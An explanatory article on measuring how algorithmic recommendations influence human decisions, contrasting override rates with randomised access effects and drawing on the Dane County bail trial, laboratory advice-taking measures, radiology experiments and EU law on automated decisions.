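# Measuring whether AI recommendations change decisions when humans can override them

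## The question, and why the override rate does not answer it

Algorithmic decision support gives a person an algorithm's estimate or advice and leaves the decision to that person. Courts use it to set bail, hospitals to read scans, banks to make loans, and child-protection offices to choose which reports to investigate. Much of the research on these systems examines the algorithms' accuracy and bias. The advice's effect on people's decisions is a separate question and is hard to measure, because people can reject the advice and may know things the algorithm does not.

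At a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge has two main options: a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the arrested person must pay to the court before release. In some cases the judge also has an algorithm's recommendation of one or the other, which she is free to refuse. If the algorithm recommends cash bail and she imposes it, the recommendation may not have affected her decision, because she might have chosen cash bail from the file alone.

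To know whether the recommendation changed a decision, one would have to compare two decisions by the same judge about the same person, one made with the recommendation and one without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse a randomised trial they ran in that court and write these potential decisions as D(1) and D(0). The recommendation changed the decision if the two differ. Each hearing happens only once, so one of the two is never observed, and a study has to use comparable cases in its place. The access effect is the average difference in decisions between cases where the judge sees the algorithm's output and comparable cases where she does not.

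### What the algorithm has and what the judge has

The Dane County tool, the Public Safety Assessment, computes three risk scores: for missing a court date, for a new crime, and for a new violent crime. Each score is a prediction, an estimate of what the person will do, with no advice attached. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, and produces either "signature bond" or "cash bail". That is a recommendation. Somebody chose the formula, and a county with more patience for missed hearings could choose another and get different advice from identical scores. (Where a judge sees scores and advice together, the access effect covers both. Isolating the advice takes an event in which the recommendation changed and the prediction did not, as in the studies of Kentucky bail and US immigration detention.)

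An override is a final decision that differs from a recommendation the judge has seen. If she never saw the recommendation, the difference is a disagreement, not an override.

The assessment uses criminal history and age. These are hard information, meaning facts recorded in a form that a model can use. Soft information is what the decision-maker learns from conversation, observation or context and the model never receives. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) gives the example of a hiring manager who learns in conversation that an applicant is interested in an area where the company wants to expand. In a bail hearing, the judge might hear the defendant's sister offer from the public gallery to drive him to his next court date. The decision-maker's information and the model's can overlap, since the manager also reads the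 résumé, but neither has to contain all of the other.

### Four ways to respond to advice

McLaughlin and Spiess ask what a decision-maker would do in a given case under each of three conditions: the algorithm recommends one option, it recommends the other, or it stays silent. Two possible decisions under three conditions make eight patterns, which they sort into four response types. In bail terms:

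| Response type | If it recommends a signature bond | If it recommends nothing | If it recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | bond | bond | bond |
| Ignore | cash | cash | cash |
| Comply | bond | bond | cash |
| Comply | bond | cash | cash |
| Defy | cash | bond | bond |
| Defy | cash | cash | bond |
| Change | cash | bond | cash |
| Change | bond | cash | bond |

The "change" type is odd because the judge would have granted a bond without a recommendation but sets cash bail when given one, whatever it recommends. Each type describes a response in a particular case, so the same judge can comply with the advice on Monday for a defendant she knows nothing about and ignore it on Tuesday because another defendant's sister is in the gallery.

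Without advice, the judge in the second "comply" row would impose cash bail. If the algorithm recommends cash bail, she imposes it, and the advice has changed nothing, even though she would have switched to a bond had it recommended one. The court's records therefore show agreement both when the advice changed her decision and when she would have made the same decision anyway.

To simplify, McLaughlin and Spiess assume that nobody defies or changes, so a recommendation can only move a decision towards itself. This assumption, called monotonicity, comes from the statistics of treatments that people don't always follow. It lets us describe every case by what the person would do without a recommendation and whether she complies with one. They argue that the other two types usually require a badly designed algorithm, perverse incentives or an unlucky relation between the model's information and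 the human's. That seems fair for a manager with a sensible hiring tool, but less obviously so for a judge who resents the tool.

They also point out that a judge's response to a recommendation depends on the whole rule that generates it, and perhaps on the interface and the judge's experience with the system. For example, a judge learns nothing about a defendant from a "cash bail" recommendation if the algorithm recommends it for everyone. A measured effect therefore applies only to the rule and setting studied, and a redesign can change it even if the judges stay the same.

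### Ninety per cent agreement, two points of influence

Counting overrides can make a judge seem to defer to an algorithm that rarely changes her decisions. Suppose Judge Adams sees 1,000 recommendations and agrees with 900. In another 1,000 comparable cases, the algorithm also runs but the court withholds its recommendations from her, and her decisions match 880 of them. Seeing the recommendations therefore raised her agreement from 88% to 90%. If the advice only ever moves decisions towards what it recommends, it changed about 20 decisions in 1,000. The other 880 agreements would have happened without it.

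Judge Baker agrees with 600 of 1,000 recommendations. When the court hides the recommendations, her decisions match only 350 of them. The advice moved her agreement by 25 percentage points, more than twelve times as much as it moved Judge Adams's. Yet because she overrides 40% of the recommendations, the same auditor might conclude that she has no use for the tool. The override rate wrongly ranks her as less influenced than Judge Adams.

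The arithmetic behind this is short:

*agreement when shown − agreement when hidden = share of decisions moved towards the advice − share moved away from it*

The override rate uses only the first term, which covers cases where the judge saw the recommendation. It does not measure what the judge would have decided without the recommendation, and collecting more of these cases would not change that.

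The right-hand side is a difference, so the gap in agreement can also mislead if some decisions move away from the advice. Judge Adams's two-point gap could mean that 2% of her decisions moved towards the advice and none moved away. It could also mean that 12% moved towards it and 10% moved away, which is the most her figures allow, since she disagreed with 12% of the hidden recommendations and 10% of the shown ones. The share of her decisions that changed is therefore between 2% and 22%. The same reasoning gives 25% to 95% for Judge Baker. These ranges are wide but do not overlap, so the ranking holds even without the assumption that nobody defies the advice.

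Sometimes the shifts cancel completely. Suppose a third judge trusts the tool in theft cases but thinks it is far too harsh in drug cases, so she leans against its advice there. Half her cases are thefts and half are drug cases. She agrees with the tool in 60% of thefts and 80% of drug cases when its advice is hidden, and in 80% of thefts and 60% of drug cases when it is shown. Overall agreement is 70% both times, yet at least one decision in five has changed. Splitting the cases by type reveals the changes, and the fall in agreement in drug cases also proves that monotonicity fails for this judge. This split would not have been possible if the pattern had depended on something nobody recorded, such as her impression of the defendant.

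The real figures from Dane County fall between those of the two invented judges. In the interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where it was shown and 69.9% of those where it was hidden, a gap of about 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. So the judge would have agreed with the tool nearly as often without seeing its recommendation. We can also calculate from their counts that she granted a signature bond in about 75% of the hidden cases. A rule that recommended a signature bond for everyone, without using any information about them, would therefore have agreed with her more often in those cases than the actual tool did. The same counts give nearly equal cash bail rates, 25.2% with the recommendation hidden and 25.6% with it shown. A court that tracked only this rate would have seen no effect, because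 the judge moved towards signature bonds where the tool recommended them and towards cash bail where it recommended cash bail.

Even a careful count of this kind covers only the decision being counted. A Dane County judge can also order monitoring, drug testing or a stay-away condition, but Ben-Michael and colleagues leave those out. If advice changed these conditions but not the choice between bond and cash, their comparison would show no change.

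### Changed, improved, informed

Whether decisions changed is the easiest thing to establish, because every case ends in a recorded decision. Determining whether they changed for the better also requires a standard of correctness and, usually, the outcome. In the bail trial, a decision is correct if it imposes cash bail on someone who would otherwise miss court or commit a crime, or grants a signature bond to someone who would not.

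The judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem called selective labels. If she grants a signature bond, the court later learns whether the person came back, but if she imposes cash bail, nobody learns what that person would have done on a signature bond. These are the people she thought risky, and a simple count of her errors would miss everyone on whom she wrongly imposed cash bail. Hiding the recommendation at random, as the Dane County trial did, makes it possible to compare error rates with and without advice despite the missing outcomes.

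The trial also shows that changing decisions does not necessarily improve them. Agreement with the tool rose, but Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report in the published version of the study that the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions. This result is not unusual. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithms; the assisted person did best in only 16. When a person and an algorithm do better together than either would alone, this is called complementarity. A high agreement rate is not evidence of it, because a person who copies every recommendation performs exactly as well as the algorithm.

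People usually defend the power to override on the ground that humans have information the model lacks, and sometimes they do. A judge who grants a bond against a recommendation of cash bail may be responding to such information, like the presence of the defendant's sister in the gallery. She may also be tired, or simply like the defendant, and a court file doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Similarly, the hiring manager in McLaughlin and Spiess's model is free to prefer applicants he gets along with, whether or not they are good workers. The overrides behind a 10% override rate could therefore all reflect insight or all be noise. Telling which requires comparing the outcomes of the overridden cases with what the model's data would have predicted, and selective labels again make that comparison difficult.

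Compliance is similarly ambiguous. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a recommendation that works as a default, which people are reluctant to depart from. A judge may hesitate to overrule a high-risk assessment, and so change her decision, even though the assessment has not altered her view of the defendant. In the paper's model, this reluctance makes people respond too much to recommendations, and withholding some of them can improve the final decisions.

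### Why European law needs the measurement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court rejected the argument of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that it only supplied scores and its customers took the decisions. It reasoned that firms could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them. A company might make a similar argument if it had a human sign off on automated decisions.

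How strongly a decision draws on a score seems to be a question about potential decisions. But the CJEU relied on an agreement rate, namely that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The rate would be the same if loan officers would have refused the same applicants without seeing the score. Inferring influence from agreement is probably safe for a consumer loan, where the officer may have little else to go on, but it would be much less reliable for a judge or a social worker with a full file and an interview.

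Article 22 may change, but its existing wording stands for now. The European Commission proposed to rework it, but the first compromise text in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the idea, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Council has since settled its negotiating position, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

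In the European Commission's online text, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to disregard or override the output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output automatically or too much. These duties do not apply yet. Under an amending regulation that the EU published in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product law already covers. Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

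The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard it is to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. It also criticizes the Act for concentrating on providers when design and context do much to cause the bias. An agency that wanted to check for over-reliance itself would have to count how often its staff followed wrong recommendations. To attribute those errors to the advice, it would also need to know how often the same staff made errors without it.

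## Laboratory experiments that record the decision before and after the advice

In a laboratory, researchers can ask someone the same question twice, whereas a bail hearing happens only once. The standard procedure in psychology is the judge-advisor system, where "judge" means anyone who makes a judgement. The participant answers alone, receives advice, then answers again. She may keep her first answer, adopt the advice or give a different answer. The experimenter usually knows the right answer and often pays for accuracy, which gives the participant some reason to take the second answer seriously.

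A participant's first answer is an imperfect proxy for the decision she would have made without advice. People sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice, and someone who has already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from someone who hasn't.

### Weight of advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the procedure to test whether people distrust algorithms. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Accurate final guesses earned entry to a raffle for $10. The advice was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, and the person's actual weight was 164 pounds. Because the advice was calculated from human guesses, the experimenters could truthfully tell some participants that it came from other people and the rest that it came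 from an algorithm.

They measured the response with the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)*

Someone who starts at 40, receives advice of 60 and ends at 50 has moved 10 of the 20 units towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1.

In four experiments with different tasks or participants, people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it:

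| Task | Participants | Average weight, "algorithm" label | Average weight, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's chart position | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a person's weight (university participants) | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, who on average predicted the opposite result. In a further experiment, 70 US national security professionals, whose jobs involve forecasting, gave little weight to advice from either source. With algorithmic advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 online volunteers. Judges and doctors probably resemble the professionals more than the volunteers, so the weights in the table may be too high for a court or a hospital.

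The gap between the two labels measures the effect of the label, not of access to advice, because every participant saw advice. Without a group that saw none, the 0.45 in the first row may include changes participants would have made anyway. A participant who first guessed 230 pounds might have lowered the guess on a second look, and the formula would count that as weight given to the advice. A control group that guessed twice without advice would show how much of the change to subtract.

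The ratio is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. The advice may still have an effect in that case, since a participant whose guess it confirms may well become more confident without changing the guess. In the photograph experiment, participants' average confidence that they were within 10 pounds rose from 71 to 80 on a 100-point scale after "algorithmic" advice. When the first estimate and the advice nearly match, small changes can produce absurd values. For example, a participant who goes from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 has a weight of 3.

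A participant can also move away from the advice. If she starts at 40, hears 60 and ends at 35, her weight is −0.25. Logg and colleagues followed earlier practice and set every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. This stops a few extreme ratios from dominating the average, but it also records a participant who moved away from the advice as one who ignored it. The adjusted data therefore satisfy monotonicity, which McLaughlin and Spiess state openly as an assumption.

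An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every participant moved halfway to the advice, or that half copied it and half ignored it. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the advice was good. One forecast in the professionals' experiment asked whether a North American country, the EU or an EU member would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advised probability was 12%, but such sanctions were imposed on 29 December. A participant who fully adopted the advice would have had a weight of 1 and made a poor forecast.

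Whether people give advice too much or too little weight depends on how much it deserves. Logg and colleagues tested this with 671 further participants. Some received the guess of one randomly chosen person, which deserves a weight of about 0.5 because the best policy is to average two equally good guesses. Others received an algorithm's estimate based on the guesses of 314 people, which deserves a weight close to 1. Participants gave the person's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.34. Both weights were too low, and the shortfall was larger for the algorithm even though participants followed it more.

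### Counting switches in yes-or-no decisions

A judge who must choose between a signature bond and cash bail can't move partway toward the advice, so for decisions like this researchers count switches. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of decisions a person switched to agree with the system, divided by the number in which the person and the system initially disagreed. This excludes cases in which the person already agreed with the system, which inflate an agreement rate.

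The switch fraction counts a mistake corrected and a right answer abandoned as the same thing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two with a pair of rates:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and is the share in which she accepted the correction.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where she was first right and the AI wrong, and is the share in which she kept her answer.

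Suppose a participant judges whether each of 200 hotel reviews is genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict:

| First answer | AI's advice | Reviews | Kept first answer | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 | 0 |

She and the AI initially disagreed on 60 reviews and she switched on 30, a switch fraction of 50%. Her relative AI reliance is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Her final agreement rate is 85%, although the advice changed only 15% of her answers.

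If she had tossed a coin at every disagreement, her switch fraction would still be about 50%, but the other two rates would also be about 50%. Someone who always switches scores 100% and 0%. The two rates add up to about 100% for anyone who switches without regard to whether the advice is right, so her total of 130% means she has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

A change that improves relative AI reliance can worsen relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment in which explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance (participants accepted more corrections) compared with explanations that only listed important features. They also lowered relative self-reliance (participants gave up more right answers) compared with no explanation. A switch fraction alone would not have shown the drop in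 self-reliance. Estimating self-reliance requires enough cases of wrong advice, so some experimenters deliberately include wrong advice.

### Following too much, or following the wrong advice

Both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates are based on how decisions turned out. But a person who follows advice that has a 90% chance of being right has decided well even when the advice turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with a rational decision-maker who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. This decision-maker has the same information as the person and knows how likely each answer is to be right in each kind of case.

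They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from her own first answer:

*γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ her first answer)*

In a two-option task, this is the switch fraction. The new part is the comparison with what the same number of switches could have achieved.

Suppose 40 of the 60 disagreements in the hotel example concern long reviews, where the AI is right in 36, and the other 20 concern short reviews, where the participant is right in 16. The rational decision-maker follows the AI on every long review and the participant's first answer on every short one. Adding the 120 reviews that both got right from the start gives 172 correct out of 200, or 86%. Always following the AI would give 80%, and the participant reached 79%.

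Now restrict the rational decision-maker to 30 switches, the number the participant made. He spends them all on long reviews, where on average 27 will be right. He keeps the first answer on the other ten long reviews, where one is right, and on the 20 short ones, where 16 are. His total is 164, or 82%. The participant's shortfall of seven points then splits in two:

- She lost four points (86 − 82) because she switched too rarely. This is the reliance loss.
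- She lost three points (82 − 79) because she switched on the wrong reviews. This is the discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the six points gained from making the best use of both sources instead of using the better one alone. This makes experiments with different tasks easier to compare. Even the rational decision-maker in this example would score only 90% on relative AI reliance and 80% on relative self-reliance, because his sensible rules sometimes fail.

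The benchmark is the weak point, because real reviews don't come labelled as one of two kinds. If the analyst treats each review as its own kind, the "rational" decision-maker is using hindsight. Guo and colleagues treat that calculation as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and check that the result holds on data they set aside.

Their reanalyses of published experiments show why the split is useful. In one experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Explaining the advice did not improve performance, and the experimenters suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirms that participants relied on the AI too much but finds that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions.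 General warnings not to trust the AI would therefore have helped little, but information about where it tends to fail might have helped more. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. Such a study provides little evidence about whether people are capable of complementarity.

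### What asking for a first answer does

All these measures require an answer given before the advice, which most workplaces don't collect. A Dane County judge who receives a recommendation sees it before committing to a decision. If committing to an answer makes people less willing to change it, the laboratory procedure will underestimate the influence of advice in her court.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI tool gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis.

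The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those in which they and the AI had disagreed. Radiologists who saw the output from the start agreed with it more often, on 91% of findings compared with 89%. Both figures are high partly because most findings were absent and easy to dismiss. When the AI had flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the output from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the eight. A researcher with data only from the eight would miss this difference and conclude that the tool had almost no influence.

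The paper's counts allow a rough comparison of the two ways to measure influence. The second group's revisions raised its agreement by about 0.6 percentage points, so it must have agreed on slightly more than 88% of findings before seeing the AI output. The group that saw the output immediately agreed on 91%, which suggests an access effect of two or three points, several times the before-and-after change.

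The flag's effect also shows up around the 60% threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence hardly differs between the two sides, so the larger jump in the first group is close to what a recommendation effect would look like. The second group had made nearly all their diagnoses before they saw a flag, so most of their jump must come from the findings themselves.

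More agreement with the AI did little to improve accuracy. Radiologists were 91% accurate when they saw the AI's output immediately and 90% accurate when they gave a first answer before seeing it, while the AI alone reached 94%. On findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, which makes the reference answers most reliable, seeing the output immediately was associated with higher accuracy when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and lower accuracy when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

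The experiment is too small to establish the size of the effect. Fogliato and colleagues balanced the groups by experience and by earlier work labelling images for AI, but a few unusually independent radiologists among the eight could account for much of the gap. They estimated beforehand only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement, and they used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. The participants also knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

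Experiments with lay participants have given mixed results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed one in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's advice and those who did not. On the decision-theoretic measure, answering first brought people closer to following the AI as often as they should (a lower reliance loss), but they got no better at choosing when to follow it (a slightly higher discrimination loss).

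Recording a first answer shows how a person treats advice after forming her own opinion, so it is the right test for a workplace that plans to make staff decide first. An experimenter who wants to learn what happens when people see the advice along with the file has to compare them with others who never see the advice.

### Influence and performance

A person's accuracy with AI advice doesn't measure the advice's influence, because the change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the number of answers corrected and the number spoiled. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) criticises research that treats accuracy and influence as the same thing. In the hotel example, the participant corrected 24 answers and spoiled 6, so her accuracy rose from 70% to 79%. A cautious participant who corrected 18 and spoiled none would also reach 79%, as would a credulous one who corrected 36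 and spoiled 18, but their switch fractions would be 30% and 90%.

Still, this literature has mainly been about performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone, human or AI (g = −0.23). If the law requires a person to decide, as it may in court, the relevant comparison is with people alone.

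The average combines opposite effects. When the AI alone outperformed the human alone, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54), but when the human was better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same interface for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI also 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice on it, which in Guo and colleagues' terms would mean a smaller discrimination loss. The pooled scores can't confirm this because they don't show which answers people changed.

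### Generative AI and language-model advice

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of large language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents carried out the whole review, from searching for papers to extracting results, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. The agreement with the earlier analysis is reassuring because the two share almost no studies. But both measure performance, so readers can't tell from them how often people changed their answers.

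Language models usually give reasons with their advice, which might help a person spot a mistake or might simply persuade her. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance on AI advice, meaning following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

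Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for recording their decisions, though it is cheaper. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the advice. An agency that surveyed its staff about their trust in a new tool would learn little about how they use it.

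## Dane County: hiding the recommendation from a judge at random

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County ran a trial with Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab in which a judge saw an algorithm's output in some cases, chosen at random, but not in others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. Jason Hanson, a court commissioner whom the research papers call a judge, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases.

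### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment works like a points table. Its inputs are nine factors from the person's criminal history and current charge, plus age. Race and gender are not among them. Ben-Michael and colleagues list the points that each fact adds:

| Fact | Missing court | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or under) |
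| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1 (2 if both a misdemeanour and a felony) | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 if more than once) | 1 (2 if more than once) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |

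Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. He gets 4 points for the risk of missing court, 7 for the risk of a new crime and 2 for the risk of a new violent crime. Fixed bands convert the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, giving him a 4 for missing court and a 5 for a new crime. The violence score is a yes-or-no flag that requires at least 4 points, so he isn't flagged.

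The county uses a formula called the Decision-Making Framework to turn the scores into a recommendation. The formula also recommends how closely the county should supervise the person after release, which matters for interpreting the trial.

### Even and odd case numbers

A clerk numbered each case in sequence as it entered the system, and county staff calculated the assessment for every case. If the number was even, they printed the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history, and gave copies to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. If it was odd, the software blocked printing. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, explain that cases had to be assigned instantly because a delay could keep someone in jail longer. Everyone at the hearing could see the case number and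 notice a missing printout, and no official they spoke to could think of a way to manipulate the assignment.

At about the same time, the county also cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, stopped requiring drug tests of every defendant and began sending text reminders of court dates. Comparing the years before and after its introduction would have mixed the assessment's effect with the effects of these other changes. Comparing even-numbered with odd-numbered cases avoids this problem because both groups went through the same changes.

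The rule applied to each hearing separately, so someone arrested twice could have a printout at one hearing and none at the next. The commissioner might then remember what was on the first printout. To limit this problem, the published analyses keep only each person's first hearing. That leaves 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, 943 with the printout hidden and 948 with it shown.

Even without the printout, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could look up court records on a computer at his desk. The prosecutor usually had a short summary of the person's record, and the defence lawyer might mention a job, a family or years of residence in the county. Hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes.

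Hanson told the researchers that he first read the score for missing court and any recent missed dates, then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor didn't always know about. He said he paid little attention to the violence flag. He also paid less attention to the recommendation than to the scores, because he suspected it came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence. The trial therefore measures the access effect of the whole printout. If he set cash bail because the printout showed him a pending case, he moved towards the recommendation without being persuaded by it, or even by the score.

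He also said he got better at guessing what the hidden printouts would have shown. If his guesses were good, the hidden cases came to resemble the shown ones, and the trial understates the effect of introducing the assessment in a court that has never used it.

### How the decisions changed

Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge went against the recommendation in slightly over 30% of cases. That figure comes from the hidden cases, so these were disagreements, not overrides. In the shown cases he overrode about 24%. Splitting their counts by what the tool recommended shows where the 5.6-point rise in agreement occurred:

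| Recommendation | Decision matched it, hidden | Decision matched it, shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Either | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

Agreement rose by about eight points when the tool recommended cash bail and by about three when it recommended a signature bond. Even when he had the printout, the judge rejected nearly half of the cash bail recommendations.

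His moves in the two directions cancelled out, leaving 705 signature bonds in each arm. Imai and colleagues, who analysed the same trial first, compared how often he used each type of bail, so they found little overall effect on his decisions.

They also found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it scored as risky. In their counts, 79% of women got a signature bond when the printout was hidden and 84% when it was shown, but only 400 of the defendants were women, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

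Greiner and colleagues also noticed that bail types and amounts varied less when the commissioner had the printout, a strong effect that an agreement rate would miss. A tool can make decisions more uniform without changing the average, which might matter to a court concerned about treating similar people differently.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results for all 30 months of the trial. Decisions again moved modestly in the direction of the recommendations. The effect was clearer among people with a new-crime score of 5, like the shoplifter above. They received a signature bond in 58% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and 45% when it was shown. Most of that difference was due to more use of cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% of cases to 30%.

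### Counting errors that nobody can observe

Finding out whether these changes were improvements is harder. Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision correct or incorrect according to what the person would do on a signature bond. For new crimes, which the data record as new arrests, there are four possibilities:

| On a signature bond, the person | Judge grants a signature bond | Judge imposes cash bail |
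|---|---|---|
| would reoffend | false negative | true positive |
| would not reoffend | true negative | false positive |

A false negative is a release followed by a new crime, and a false positive is an unnecessary cash bail. Because of selective labels, the court can count both groups in the middle column but can't tell the two groups in the last column apart. The judge's total number of errors therefore can't be known, with or without the printout.

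The change in his errors is knowable, however. Since case numbers decided who had a printout, the two arms contain comparable people, and the same share of each would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Every such person is either a true negative or a false positive:

*true negatives + false positives = share who would not reoffend on a signature bond*

The right-hand side is the same in both arms. If the printout raises the share of true negatives by two points, it must lower the share of false positives by two points:

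*change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)*

The court can observe true negatives, so it can calculate this change without ever identifying a single false positive. Theorem 1 in Ben-Michael and colleagues combines the two kinds of error:

*change in expected loss = change in false negatives − ℓ × change in true negatives*

Here ℓ is the harm of an unnecessary cash bail relative to the harm of a release followed by a new crime. Setting ℓ to 1 counts both errors equally and gives the change in the error rate. (The running text just before the theorem appears to drop the minus sign from the second equation above, but the theorem has it.)

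Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each arm:

| | Hidden | Shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 160 | 150 | −10 |
| Released and not rearrested | 580 | 600 | +20 |
| Cash bail | 260 | 250 | −10 |
| Unnecessary cash bail, if 700 people would not reoffend | 120 | 100 | −20 |
| Unnecessary cash bail, if 800 people would not reoffend | 220 | 200 | −20 |

With the printout, the judge makes 10 fewer false negatives and 20 fewer false positives, so his errors fall by 30 in 1,000, or three percentage points. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 would stay out of trouble, but the last two rows show that the fall is the same whatever the number is. The error rate does depend on it, dropping from 28% to 25% if the number is 700 and from 38% to 35% if it is 800.

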